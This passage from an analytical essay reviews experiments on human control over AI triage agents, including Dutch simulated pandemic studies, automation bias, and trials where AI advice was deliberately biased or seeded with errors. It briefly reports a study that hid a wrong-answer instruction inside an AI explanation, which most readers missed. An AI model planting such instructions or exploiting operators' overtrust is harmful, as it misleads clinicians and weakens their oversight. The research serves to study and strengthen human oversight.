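Participants had already worked through 48 patients before they tried the autonomous agent. The later rounds may have been easier because of practice or harder because of tiredness. After an hour or more of making decisions, participants may also have resented losing that power more than people who had never had it would. Van den Bosch and colleagues therefore randomized the order of the three designs in their later experiment.

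The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which design people preferred. In one place, three of the seven preferred the advice design and two more wanted to combine it with the divided design. Elsewhere, five ranked the advice design first, which is compatible if the two who wanted a combination also ranked advice first. But the paper also states that all seven preferred the advice design, which cannot be right, because one participant favoured the autonomous design as long as a person could overrule it.

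Other numbers are inconsistent too. The paper describes five people who felt overloaded in the divided design and two who did not, although only six took part. It also reports an average score of 3.67 from five people for the autonomous design, which five whole-number answers cannot produce. These errors don't change the broad pattern, since six of the seven ranked the autonomous design last and explained why. But the exact counts are weak evidence, especially because each person is a seventh of the sample.

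### Three types of explanation

The advice design used three kinds of explanation, some of which also appeared in the other designs. With a *confidence explanation*, the physician might learn that the agent's advice proved correct in 40 of 50 similar cases. If the agent recommends a ward bed for a severely ill woman of 74, a *feature attribution* might show that her age and poor fitness counted towards the ward and her severe symptoms counted against it. A *contrastive explanation* would give the agent's reasons for choosing the ward over intensive care.

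A record of correct advice can show that the agent predicts survival well, but not that it is right about who should get a scarce bed. Feature attributions are quick to read, particularly as highlights or graphs, but they show which features mattered, not why, and they can misrepresent how a system reached its answer. A contrastive explanation comes closest to giving a reason, but the agent has to identify the alternative the physician has in mind. That is easy when the physician has just rejected its advice, but difficult when the physician only asks "why?".

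In the divided design, contrastive explanations suited explaining why a patient went to the physician or stayed with the agent, and feature attributions suited explaining the agent's planned placements. The autonomous agent's explanations had to be brief, so feature attributions suited that design best.

The explanations in the advice design were partly artificial. Van der Waa and colleagues wrote them by hand from what the ten people behind the advice had said about their choices. The feature attribution listed the five patient characteristics those people had mentioned most often for a given placement, so it described their stated reasons rather than how the agent reached its advice.

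Participants seldom read the agent's written explanations. One complained that the text took too long to read, and others asked for pictures instead. In the divided design, two people left patients with the agent without checking its reasons because checking would have slowed them down. Reading was an even bigger problem in the autonomous design, where one participant said that reading a single explanation meant missing the decisions on three other patients. All participants felt they learned more in that design by watching what the agent did.

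Afterwards, everyone who tried the divided design called the explanations important, although the explanations' average usefulness score in the advice design was only 3.4 out of 5. Participants had also said that the advice round was too fast for them to judge the explanations properly, so they were partly rating how useful they imagined the explanations would be.

Later studies found a similar gap between liking explanations and using them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked while an AI recommended drug doses for simulated patients with sepsis. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of the four types did not correlate with how much they looked at each. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen,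 Schiller and colleagues (2026) found that nurses and shift planners liked short explanations of an AI's advice, but that the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the advice or how confident they felt.

### Why excessive trust protects itself

Van der Waa and colleagues also saw possible signs of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. Some participants relied on the agent's judgement more than their own, even though the researchers had told them to be critical. Explanations are meant to correct excessive trust, but people who trust the agent too much see no reason to read them. One participant skipped the explanations because the agent supposedly represented other doctors.

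Participants most often opened an explanation because the agent had disagreed with them. Checking only disagreements saves time, but it misses cases where a person and an agent agree for different reasons. If a physician chooses a patient for his chances of survival and the agent chooses him because he is married, a feature attribution would show the problem, but the physician has no reason to open it. The physician then trusts the agent more, and may defer to it when it next puts a married patient ahead of a sicker one.

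In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found the same habit in a much larger group. They asked 283 people online to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and made a final choice. They spent only about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it, and in all of these trials the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice.

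Time pressure could explain the Dutch results even without excessive trust, and the interviews give no way to tell the two apart. Pressure and trust may also reinforce each other. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, found that time pressure raised people's average reliance on AI advice from 0.48 to 0.54, measured by how far the advice moved their estimates. People in a hurry may therefore rely more on an agent while having less time to check it.

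Removing time pressure does not necessarily make people read the explanations. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes the full group of 38 physicians from the sepsis experiment, who had no time pressure. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and looked at these more than at the safe ones, but they did not pay noticeably more attention to the explanations. The eye-tracking sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. The unsafe advice also involved extreme doses, which an expert could recognise without help. Triage staff may lack that advantage, because a ward bed for a patient who should have had intensive care is a much less obvious mistake.

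Some clinicians would not miss the explanations. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 British clinicians about software that interprets heart tracings. Most distrusted the current software, but said they would not necessarily need to understand a future AI's reasoning if it was accurate enough. Some added that emergencies leave no time to reason about a computer's output. This is reasonable if somebody else has established the AI's accuracy, but nobody had done so for the agent the Dutch participants trusted.

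Getting people to read more would not solve the problem by itself. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, participants spent longest on explanations written as full text, but these did not help those with no previous experience of AI to tell good advice from bad. The explanations led 77% of this group to switch to the AI's answer when the AI was right and they were wrong, and 73% to switch when the AI was wrong and they were right.

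Van der Waa and colleagues propose that agents should monitor their operators' workload and reliance on them, and adjust the timing and form of their explanations accordingly. Measuring workload seems feasible, for example from physiological signals or slow responses. Detecting excessive trust is harder, because heavy reliance is excessive only if the agent is less reliable than the operator believes. The agent would have to detect when its own advice was likely to be wrong, and if it could, it should warn the physician directly instead of relying on the physician to open an explanation.

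## The pandemic triage experiment: measuring control in 21 participants

The interviews with seven health professionals suggested that people feel less in control as the agent decides more, but could not establish it. In February 2021, three months after those interviews, the TNO researchers ran an experiment with 21 participants, which Van den Bosch and colleagues published in 2025. They mainly wanted to know whether they could measure subjective, normative and moral control in a working team. Comparing the three designs was a secondary aim. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* lists this three-part measure as one of only a few attempts to make meaningful human control measurable.

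The Netherlands was then in its second wave of COVID-19. Hospitals feared "code black", a shortage of intensive care beds so severe that doctors would have to choose between patients. Code black never came into force, but the media were debating whether characteristics such as age should count, and the researchers expected this debate to make participants take the task seriously.

### Sixteen patients and nine beds

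The researchers excluded anyone who worked in or studied medicine, because they wanted participants with similar backgrounds. The 21 people they recruited were aged 19 to 47, with an average age of 27, and had all been through higher education. They worked on laptops, three to a session, after a seven-minute video and some practice with the screen.

In each round, a participant played the physician and placed 16 patients in intensive care (three beds), on a ward (six beds) or at home. Participants knew only that there would be between 12 and 20 patients. Each patient had a card with a computer-generated face, a short history, and the patient's symptom severity, fitness, age, gender, marital status and profession. Participants could take patients in any order, but patients could get worse or die while waiting. A simple health model then calculated who would still be alive one simulated day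 later. Van den Bosch and colleagues do not claim that this model is medically valid.

Participants had printed guidelines, a simplified version of the official Dutch rules for code black. The researchers told them to do good for as many patients as possible, to follow the guidelines closely, and to use their own judgement where the guidelines didn't settle a case.

Everyone did the first round without an agent, then answered the value questions, then did one round with each of the three designs in random order. The solo round came first because participants needed some experience of triage before they could say which characteristics should matter. But this order means every comparison between working alone and working with an agent is also a comparison between beginners and people who had already placed at least 16 patients.

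The random order protects comparisons among the three designs from this problem, but each design also used different patients. The researchers made four sets of 16 patients and used each set for only one kind of round, so everybody saw the same 16 patients in the divided design and a different 16 in the autonomous design. They tried to make the sets similar, but a higher score in the divided design could still come from the design or from an easier set of patients, and the data can't separate the two. Rotating the sets among the designs would have solved this without extra resources.

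### The questionnaires and scores

After each round, participants rated four statements about *subjective control* from 1 to 5:

- They found it difficult to keep an overview of the patients and resources.
- They felt time pressure when making choices.
- They made appropriate decisions for most patients, with a good distribution of care.
- Their decisions led to a good distribution of care among all the patients.

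Two of these statements are about working conditions and two about how well things turned out. None mentions control, influence or the agent. The researchers also showed participants four randomly chosen patients from the round and asked how content they were with each decision. This question is more concrete, but people can be content with a decision they had no part in.

To measure *normative control*, the researchers needed a standard for what the guidelines required. They gave all 64 patient cards to one expert, an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years of experience. For each patient, the expert judged whether intensive care, a ward bed and home treatment would each comply with the guidelines. These 192 judgements took three hours, including breaks. A participant's compliance score for a round was the share of their placements that the expert had judged compliant.

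The researchers measured *moral control* by comparing each placement with the participant's answers to the value questions. For example, if a participant favoured married patients, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, a ward bed scored 0, and home treatment scored −1. The moral score for a round was the average over its 16 patients.

The researchers also measured *moral load*, the effort people put into considering and applying moral principles. Participants rated whether they felt responsible for the patients' well-being, whether they had to make choices that the guidelines left open, whether they had to make choices they would be reluctant to make in real life, and whether they felt uncomfortable with some of their choices.

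### What differed between the rounds

Participants' sense of control did not differ reliably between the four rounds. Van den Bosch and colleagues used a Friedman test, which checks whether participants tend to rank the rounds in the same order. With four rounds, the chi-square statistic must exceed 7.81 to be significant at the 5% level. It was 6.17 for the control statements and 3.74 for contentment. Contentment was lowest in the autonomous design, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

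Moral load differed across the four rounds, with a statistic of 9.44. It was lower in the autonomous design than in each of the other three rounds, which did not differ from one another. Participants also liked the autonomous design least and found it the least believable, although they rated all three designs about equally difficult.

On average, only 54% of placements complied with the guidelines. Compliance was highest in the divided design, followed by the advice design. It was lowest in the solo round, though not reliably lower than in the autonomous design. More patients survived in the advice and divided designs than in the other rounds. For each pair of rounds, the table gives the *t* value, which is the size of the difference divided by its uncertainty. Values above about 2.09 are significant if each comparison is considered alone.

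| Rounds compared | Compliance with guidelines | Surviving patients |
|---|---|---|
| Solo and advice | 3.15 | 7.10 |
| Solo and divided | 5.58 | 2.26 |
| Solo and autonomous | 1.57 | 2.03 |
| Advice and divided | 3.31 | 2.81 |
| Advice and autonomous | 2.76 | 8.60 |
| Divided and autonomous | 8.37 | 4.94 |

With six comparisons per measure, the chance of at least one false positive is well above 5%. A standard correction raises the threshold for significance to about 2.9, and three of the results no longer reach it, including the difference in compliance between the advice and autonomous designs. The gap between the divided and autonomous designs is much too large to be affected.

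The *t* values also suggest that more patients survived in the advice design than in the divided one. If so, the design in which teams followed the guidelines most often was not the one in which the most patients survived. The survivors' average health also differed between rounds, but this is hard to interpret because the average excludes patients who died, so it can rise when more of the sickest patients die.

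The moral scores were close to zero in every round: −0.02 alone, 0.12 with advice, −0.22 in the divided design and −0.14 in the autonomous design. The differences between rounds were not significant. Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that the values they measured did not influence triage decisions, and that this measure was not sensitive enough.

### Did people have more control when they kept some decisions?

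According to the abstract, participants in the advice and divided designs felt more engaged, "were able to exercise more control", and complied better with the guidelines. But neither the two measures of subjective control nor the moral scores differed between the designs. Of the three kinds of control, only the results for normative control give the claim any statistical support.

However, "able to exercise" can reasonably refer to what the design allows. Participants could intervene during the advice and divided rounds, but not during the autonomous round. We can tell this from the design, without a questionnaire. Van den Bosch and colleagues argue that people used this opportunity. Their evidence is that teams in which a person had the final word followed the guidelines more often and kept more patients alive. They also point to the earlier interviews, in which professionals distanced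 themselves from the autonomous agent's decisions.

The paper's conclusion goes further, describing the measures of subjective control as sensitive enough to detect differences between designs, but the differences it cites are in believability, engagement and moral load. It also says that people were more likely to be discontent with decisions in the autonomous design, although the contentment test found no such difference.

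The designs may still have differed in how much control participants felt, even though the test found no effect. The test statistic can be converted into Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement that is 0 if participants' rankings of the rounds cancel out and 1 if everyone ranks the rounds identically. *W* is about 0.17 for moral load, which counted as an effect, and 0.11 for felt control, which didn't. Both tests used answers from only 19 people, so a moderate effect on felt control could easily have gone undetected. Labeling one result "effect" and the other "no effect" makes the difference between them look much larger than it is.

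The wording of the statements may also have hidden a difference. Someone watching an autonomous agent makes no choices, so they have little reason to report time pressure. Low time pressure counts as a sign of control in the questionnaire, so having nothing to do can raise a participant's score. Van den Bosch and colleagues identify a similar problem with the last statement. A participant with no influence over the agent might still think it distributed care well, or might take "my decisions" to exclude the agent's.

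The 2021 interview study included responsibility for patients and comfort with decisions in its statements about felt control, but the 2025 paper puts both topics under moral load, the scale that showed an effect. The experiment's result for felt control may therefore depend partly on how the researchers sorted the statements. Responsibility belongs at least partly under control, because tracing depends on it.

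The ratings also fit poorly with what people told the experimenter. Participants reported a fairly good overview and not too much time pressure on the questionnaire, but many admitted in conversation that they had found the task difficult, and some worried about whether they had done the right thing. The researchers took the average contentment score of 3.1 as a sign that people felt in control. If this scale ran from 1 to 5, as most of the others did, that score is barely above the middle.

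It would be better to ask participants directly about their influence, for example whether they could have changed where a patient went if they had wanted to. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest recreating a situation afterwards, having the participant make the decision again, and interviewing them about it. This would show whether they remember having a choice. It takes much longer than a questionnaire but relies less on people's memory of how they felt 16 patients earlier.

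### What a low moral load means

If an agent could take some of the moral load off physicians, that would count in its favour. In *Pandemiedraaiboeken in gesimuleerde triagesessies* (Olthuis, Abma and Oerlemans, 2021), Dutch hospital teams practised the real code black rules on fictitious patients. The researchers concluded that ranking patients this way can be mentally taxing even in a simulation. They class such decisions among events that can cause moral injury, and recommend that hospitals support triage teams afterwards.

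But the experiment doesn't show that it can. Three of the four statements about moral load refer to choices the participant made, and in the autonomous design participants made none. Their scores would fall even if watching the agent greatly troubled them. A physician who has to explain a placement to a patient's family the next morning may also feel a burden that a questionnaire given at the end of the round can't measure.

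Low moral load may also be a sign of detachment. Several participants said they felt less involved in the autonomous round. A physician might feel untroubled because the agent follows their considered instructions or because they have stopped paying attention, and could give the same answers in either case. Asking participants to explain a few of the agent's placements would help distinguish the two.

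### What the compliance scores measure

In the autonomous design, participants supplied settings for the agent's formula but did not place any patients themselves. The compliance score for that round therefore measures how well the formula did on one set of 16 patients with the different settings the 21 participants supplied. It is some evidence about the agent, but very little about anyone's power to make it follow the guidelines.

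The formula was also supposed to follow participants' values, which could conflict with the guidelines. According to Olthuis and colleagues, the official rules first give priority to patients with a clearly better chance of surviving intensive care. Ties go to patients who will probably need the bed for less time, then to healthcare workers who had risky contact with COVID-19 patients while protective equipment was scarce, and then to younger age groups. If patients are still tied, the team draws lots. Gender and marital status are not criteria. An agent whose operator prefers older patients, women or married people will sometimes break these rules by doing what its operator asked. Low compliance in the autonomous design could therefore partly reflect *moral* control, but the paper doesn't report how many participants held values that conflicted with the guidelines.

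The divided design's score combines the agent's decisions with the participant's. It could be high because people used the time they saved to make better decisions, or because the agent did well on the patients it kept. The agent's decisions can't explain the whole result, since the autonomous design used the same formula and scored much lower. This is probably the best evidence in the experiment that the human contribution mattered, although the two designs had different patients. Scoring the agent's and the participant's placements separately would strengthen the argument, as would running the autonomous agent on the patients from the divided design, which requires no new participants.

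Nobody could have scored 100% on compliance, because there were too few intensive care beds. Suppose the expert accepted only intensive care for six of the 16 patients. With three beds, and none becoming free during the round, at least three of those patients must go somewhere the expert rejected, so the best possible score is 13 out of 16, or 81%. Van den Bosch and colleagues explain that they created this shortage on purpose, but they don't give the best possible score for each set. Without it, compliance of 54% could reflect anything from careless triage to nearly the best possible result.

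The expert judged each patient individually, without knowing how many beds were free, but participants also had to think about the next patient. If one intensive care bed is left when a severely ill but fairly fit man arrives, a participant might send him to the ward, expecting him to survive there, and keep the bed for somebody sicker. The expert would count this decision as a violation even if it saved a life.

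Van den Bosch and colleagues believe that many participants did this, and that relaxing the guidelines for individuals raised compliance for the whole group. They later acknowledge that their data can't show whether participants used this strategy or whether it worked. By the expert's count, it could hardly have worked. Giving the man the bed leads to one violation, because the sicker patient who comes later can't have it, but denying him the bed is also one violation. Saving the bed may still be the right decision, because more patients may survive, but it can't raise the compliance score.

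A different expert might also have given different answers. Olthuis and colleagues ran eight sessions in four hospitals, mostly with teams of three or four medical specialists. They asked each team which of eight patients should get the bed if there was only one, who should get the second if there were two, and so on. The teams used the same rules but didn't always agree. Three teams thought a pregnant woman of 40 with COVID-19 had a clearly better chance of survival than older patients with other illnesses. A fourth team disagreed and would have drawn lots between her and a man of 54 with diabetes and high blood pressure.

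The teams disagreed most sharply about a severely depressed young woman who had attempted suicide. The rules, strictly applied, put her first because she was young, had a good chance of survival and would need the bed only briefly. Most teams gave her the first bed, but one put her last and another gave her no bed. Many of the other disagreements resulted from how the intensive care specialist estimated a patient's chances or length of stay, which these specialists found difficult to do.

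This suggests a better way to score compliance. Several experts could rank all 16 patients for the available beds, and researchers could then check whether a team gave the beds to highly ranked patients. Where the experts disagreed, the score could accept more than one answer. These rankings would still be a little unfair to participants, who didn't know who would arrive next, so the experts should also judge some decisions using only what a participant knew at the time. Van den Bosch and colleagues agree that judgements in context would have been better, but point out that such judgements take far more work.

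### An agent that scored below zero on its operator's values

Van den Bosch and colleagues think the moral scores were close to zero because their questions about values were too shallow. People answered a few abstract questions about age or marriage, without facing anyone who would lose a bed as a result. The researchers suggest using conversations or immersive scenarios to bring out values that people hold more firmly. They also consider that participants may have had no strong views about these characteristics, or that the patient cards may not have stirred any moral feelings.

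These could all explain why people's *own* decisions did not match their answers, but not the result for the autonomous design. The agent in that round used the participant's answers directly, however shallow they were, and had no emotional reaction to the cards. If the moral score measured whether decisions follow stated values, it should have been clearly positive in this round, but it was −0.14.

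The scores in the autonomous design had a standard deviation of only 0.11. With 21 participants, that puts the average almost six standard errors below zero, too far to be a random fluctuation. The paper's test found no departure from zero because it pooled all four rounds, including the advice design, where the scores varied widely.

A shortage of beds can lower the score by itself. Suppose a participant favours married patients, eight of the 16 patients are married, all nine beds are used and seven patients go home. If the agent ignores marriage, married patients will on average get 1.5 of the three intensive care beds, and 3.5 married patients will be sent home. The score is then 1.5 − 3.5 = −2 points, or −0.125 per patient over the round, close to the −0.14 that the researchers found.

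Even an agent that cared only about marriage could not score much higher. It would give all three intensive care beds to married patients and put the other five on the ward, earning 3 points, or 0.19 per patient. Under this scoring, the full range runs from about −0.13 for an agent that ignores a value to 0.19 for one that cares about nothing else.

These figures assume that only the patients a participant favours can gain or lose points. The paper doesn't explain how unmarried patients count in this example. If sending an unmarried patient home scores +1 and giving one intensive care scores −1, an agent that ignored marriage would average exactly 0, and one that considered only marriage could reach about 0.63. Bed limits would then be a much smaller problem, and something else would have to explain the negative score.

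Medical need is the most likely explanation. The value questions covered only choices between patients with equal medical needs, but the moral score covers every placement. A married patient with mild symptoms would normally go home. If the participant favours married patients, this scores −1, even though the participant never wanted mildly ill people to have scarce beds. In the agent's formula, each step in symptom severity is worth a full point, whereas being married instead of single changes the total by only 0.4. The agent can therefore take marriage into account exactly as instructed and still make many placements that the moral score counts as inconsistent.

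The reported standard deviation raises a further doubt about how the researchers calculated the score. In the advice design it was 0.98, which is about as large as it can be for an average that has to lie between −1 and +1. Nearly every participant would have had to score close to one extreme or the other, which is hardly possible when six of the nine beds are on the ward and a ward bed counts as 0. Perhaps the researchers added up points for the four characteristics, so that one placement could count for more than one point, but they don't say how they combined them.

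Because the agent is a formula, researchers could test its tracking much more directly by reversing the participant's answers, as in the example of the librarian and the nurse, and counting how many of the 16 placements change. If none change, the participant's values made no difference. If five patients' placements change, researchers can ask the participant which placements they prefer for those patients. To test people's own decisions, researchers could use pairs of patients who are identical except for one characteristic, such as marriage, and show them in different rounds with the same beds free, so that medical need and bed limits affect both patients equally.

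### What happens when people get used to an agent

Each participant spent only one round with each design. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect control to improve over time, as people learn to predict what their machine will do. Control could also get worse if people stop checking. A single round can't show either change, and most other experiments have the same limitation.

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's advice. Only 51 examined whether the effect of the advice changed with repeated use or persisted after the advice stopped. Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects that such trials tend to mix. They define these effects for individual decisions, but using whole rounds makes more sense in the triage simulation. The beds one patient takes affect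 the next patient, and all the beds are empty again when a new round begins.

Imagine that four groups do six rounds each, and that we compare their compliance in the sixth. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Rounds 1 to 5 | Round 6 | Compliance in round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | No advice | 50% |
| No advice | Advice | 62% |
| Advice | Advice | 56% |
| Advice | No advice | 45% |

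The *immediate effect* of advice on people who have never had it before is 62 − 50 = 12 points. The *habituation effect*, the change that comes from being used to advice, is 56 − 62 = −6 points. The *global effect* of having advice all the time instead of never is the sum of these two, 12 − 6 = 6 points. The *skilling effect*, which remains when the advice is taken away, is 45 − 50 = −5 points. A hospital that measured only the global effect would see a modest benefit, but would miss that the benefit had halved and that its physicians now did worse without the agent than colleagues who had never used one.

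The benefit might have shrunk because physicians began to accept everything the agent recommended, or because they became annoyed with it and began to ignore good advice. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing people as well, because these problems need opposite remedies and can't be distinguished from the numbers alone.

If physicians' behavior changes as they use the agent, a trial that shows each physician advice for a random half of their patients and compares the two halves gives a misleading answer, though it may seem simpler. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time in choices between two options. Switching from the rejected option to the recommended one then raises a physician's chance of being right from 20% to 80%, a gain of 60 points. Suppose also that constant use makes physicians 20 percentage points more likely to follow the agent, on top of any immediate effect. This adds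 0.2 × 60 = 12 points to the benefit of constant advice. Physicians who get advice only half the time develop only about half of that habit, so in the long run the trial would underestimate the benefit by about 6 points.

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design. Some people always receive advice and some never do. Others start without it and gain it at different times, while the rest start with it and lose it at different times. The group that never receives advice would solve the biggest problem with the Dutch solo round, because it would show how much people improve through practice alone.

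A study of 21 people is too small for this design. Five rounds would require ten different schedules, with about two participants on each. In one set of Wang and Baiocchi's simulations, decision-makers became increasingly likely to follow the algorithm. To estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising individual decisions, the design needed more than about 175 decision-makers when this tendency was strong and almost 3,700 when it was weak. The trials in their review had a median of 89. They suggest that smaller studies consider giving each person advice either throughout or not at all, although this measures only the global effect.

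A few modest changes would probably help a small triage experiment more. Researchers could rotate the patient sets, balance the order of the designs, and add a second solo round at the end. If compliance in that round was as high as in the advice design, practice could explain the whole apparent benefit of the advice. If it was lower, the advice probably helped, although participants might also have been tired or come to depend on the agent. The autonomous design would get a fairer test if some participants used it for several rounds and could revise their answers in between.

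The simulation gave each participant a separate set of beds, but physicians in a real hospital trial would share them. If an agent advises one physician to send more patients to intensive care, colleagues working without advice will find fewer beds free. Their patients may then do worse, which would make the advice look better than it is. Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning whole groups or hospitals to the same schedule in such cases, so a trial needs many hospitals as well as many physicians.

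## Biased advice: whether people correct an AI that is wrong

The scores from the experiment with 21 participants couldn't distinguish operators who influenced the team from operators who went along with an agent that happened to be right. Researchers can tell them apart by making the agent wrong on purpose. If the team decides well even when the advice is bad, the operator is correcting the agent. If it decides well only when the advice is good, the agent is determining the outcome, however much control the operator reports.

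Suppose the last intensive care bed should go to the patient more likely to survive, and that an unfit man of 52 is more likely to survive than a fit woman of 74. If the agent recommends the man and the physician agrees, researchers learn almost nothing about control. So they show the same two patients to other physicians, using an agent with a deliberately planted flaw that makes it recommend the woman. Physicians who still give the man the bed are acting on the patients' chances of survival rather than on the advice. A questionnaire might not distinguish these physicians from those who followed the flawed agent.

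Researchers test tracking by changing the reason for a decision, which should change the decision too. When they plant an error, they change only the AI's advice, so the decision should stay the same because the reason for it hasn't changed.

### Following bad advice and missing what the AI missed

Automation bias, which van der Waa and colleagues suspected in some of their interviewees, leads to two kinds of mistake. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes *commission errors*, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it, and *omission errors*, in which a clinician fails to act because the AI did not prompt them. In the advice design, a physician makes a commission error by sending a severely ill patient home on the agent's recommendation. Omission errors are a bigger danger in the divided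 design, where the physician may never look at a patient the agent kept.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a breast-screening experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The drop was smaller but still large for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

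In a smaller study that Sánchez also reviews, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Working alone, they typically found 71% of the cancers the AI missed, but only 39% when working with the AI. The AI's error was to give no prompt for these cancers, and the readers apparently took that as a sign that there was nothing to find.

*Do as AI say* describes experiments in which physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether they were told it came from an AI or from another person. Physicians with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with advice. Replacing the agent with an experienced colleague would therefore not remove the problem, although one colleague's mistakes reach fewer patients than a flaw in software that many hospitals use.

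Noticing a bad recommendation doesn't necessarily make people wary of the next one. Van den Bosch and colleagues discuss a study by Textor and colleagues in which people disagreed with an agent's unethical recommendations but kept some trust in it as a teammate.

### The triage study with a biased agent

Before they compared the three team designs, the Dutch researchers tested whether keeping a person in the loop is enough to prevent biased decisions (Van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023, *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*). Participants triaged patients in a simulated pandemic with an agent that gave them advice and extra information about each patient. The advice was sound in one condition and deliberately biased in the other. The researchers wanted to see whether participants would correct the bias before it affected patients.

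The results suggested that participants did not correct the biased agent. Van der Stigchel and colleagues call the study exploratory and conclude only that people "may not be sufficiently in control" to correct such an agent. In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a master's thesis on what appears to be the same experiment, Van der Stigchel (2021) states more firmly that participants were not resilient to the bias. According to the thesis, the experiment used the advice design without explanations. Explanations might have exposed the flaw, but only if participants had read them more often than the interviewed health professionals did.

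Participants made every placement themselves, but the agent's bias apparently affected the outcome. People may fail to correct a bias because they don't notice it, in which case they need better information. They may also notice it but lack the time or confidence to act, and then need a slower pace or clearer authority.

Bias is also harder to notice than an ordinary mistake, because it is a pattern across patients. An agent might recommend intensive care for 60% of married patients but only 40% of equally ill single patients. Each recommendation may look defensible, and an operator who sees one patient at a time has little chance of spotting the 20-point gap. Researchers can measure how much of the gap remains in the operator's final placements. If it is 5 points, for example, the operator has removed three quarters of it.

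That calculation needs a round without advice for comparison, since operators may already favour married patients. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term "compound human-AI bias" for the interplay between human and machine biases. An operator who shares the agent's bias has no reason to object to its advice.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment that included decisions made without advice. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or contact the police, and were told to contact the police only if they believed the man might turn violent. For each call, the researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion across participants.

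Participants' decisions were not biased when they had no advice. When a biased algorithm made recommendations, both clinicians and laypeople chose to call the police more often if the man was African-American or Muslim. But according to *Just Following AI Orders*, which reports the same experiment, participants kept their unbiased judgement when the algorithm gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation. This suggests that a triage agent might do less damage by reporting a low chance of survival than by recommending a ward bed, though a biased estimate could still mislead.

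### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether physicians with training in AI would catch errors planted in a language model's advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, May 2025) set out the plan before the trial began, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendation for each. About 70% in each of the trial's two groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

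Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
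|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points for the reasoning score (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and 18.3 points for the first-choice diagnosis (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so they understate the effect of wrong advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the sound cases (90.5%), it chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed ones, which gives its overall average of 76.1%. The physicians had some control, because they often reached the right diagnosis despite the wrong advice or without having looked at it.

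The drop from 90.5% to about 62% also can't all be attributed to the wrong advice. The first group had correct advice on the same three cases, which may have lifted its members above what they could manage alone, and the trial had no group without advice. If, purely for illustration, unaided physicians would have diagnosed 75% of these cases correctly, the wrong advice would account for about 13 points of the drop and the absence of correct advice for the other 16 or so. Even physicians who spotted every planted error might have done worse than the first group, because they would still have had to find the right diagnosis themselves.

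The trial also can't show whether the course helped. Sánchez points out that it had no untrained group, so we know only that 20 hours of training did not prevent the effect.

Trainee radiologists had similar difficulty in a simulation that used breast-imaging cases and risk estimates generated by ChatGPT-4 Turbo. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that they chose the right management in 84.0% of 150 assessments made with a correct estimate and 67.3% of 150 made with a deliberately wrong one. Early-stage trainees did much worse with wrong estimates, while advanced trainees' performance was stable. But the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment also did worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital should not assume that its senior staff will catch an agent's errors.

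### Why counting overrides is not enough

An *override* is a decision that departs from or reverses the agent's advice or action. Hospitals that use AI in triage can easily calculate how often their staff override it, but this rate is a poor measure of control unless we also know which suggestions were wrong.

In an invented example, an agent suggests placements for 16 patients and is wrong about 4 of them. One operator overrides 3 of the 4 wrong suggestions and 1 of the 12 right ones. Another operator also overrides 4 suggestions but picks them without regard to whether they are correct, so on average 1 of the 4 is wrong and 3 are right.

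| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides among the 4 wrong suggestions | 3 (75%) | 1 (25%) |
| Overrides among the 12 right suggestions | 1 (8%) | 3 (25%) |
| Overrides among all 16 suggestions | 4 (25%) | 4 (25%) |
| Correct placements, at best | 14 | 10 |

Both operators have an override rate of 25%, but only the first exercises control. The agent alone would have placed 12 patients correctly. The first operator can raise that to 14, while the second lowers it to 10. Both totals are maximums, because an operator who rejects a wrong placement may still choose another wrong one.
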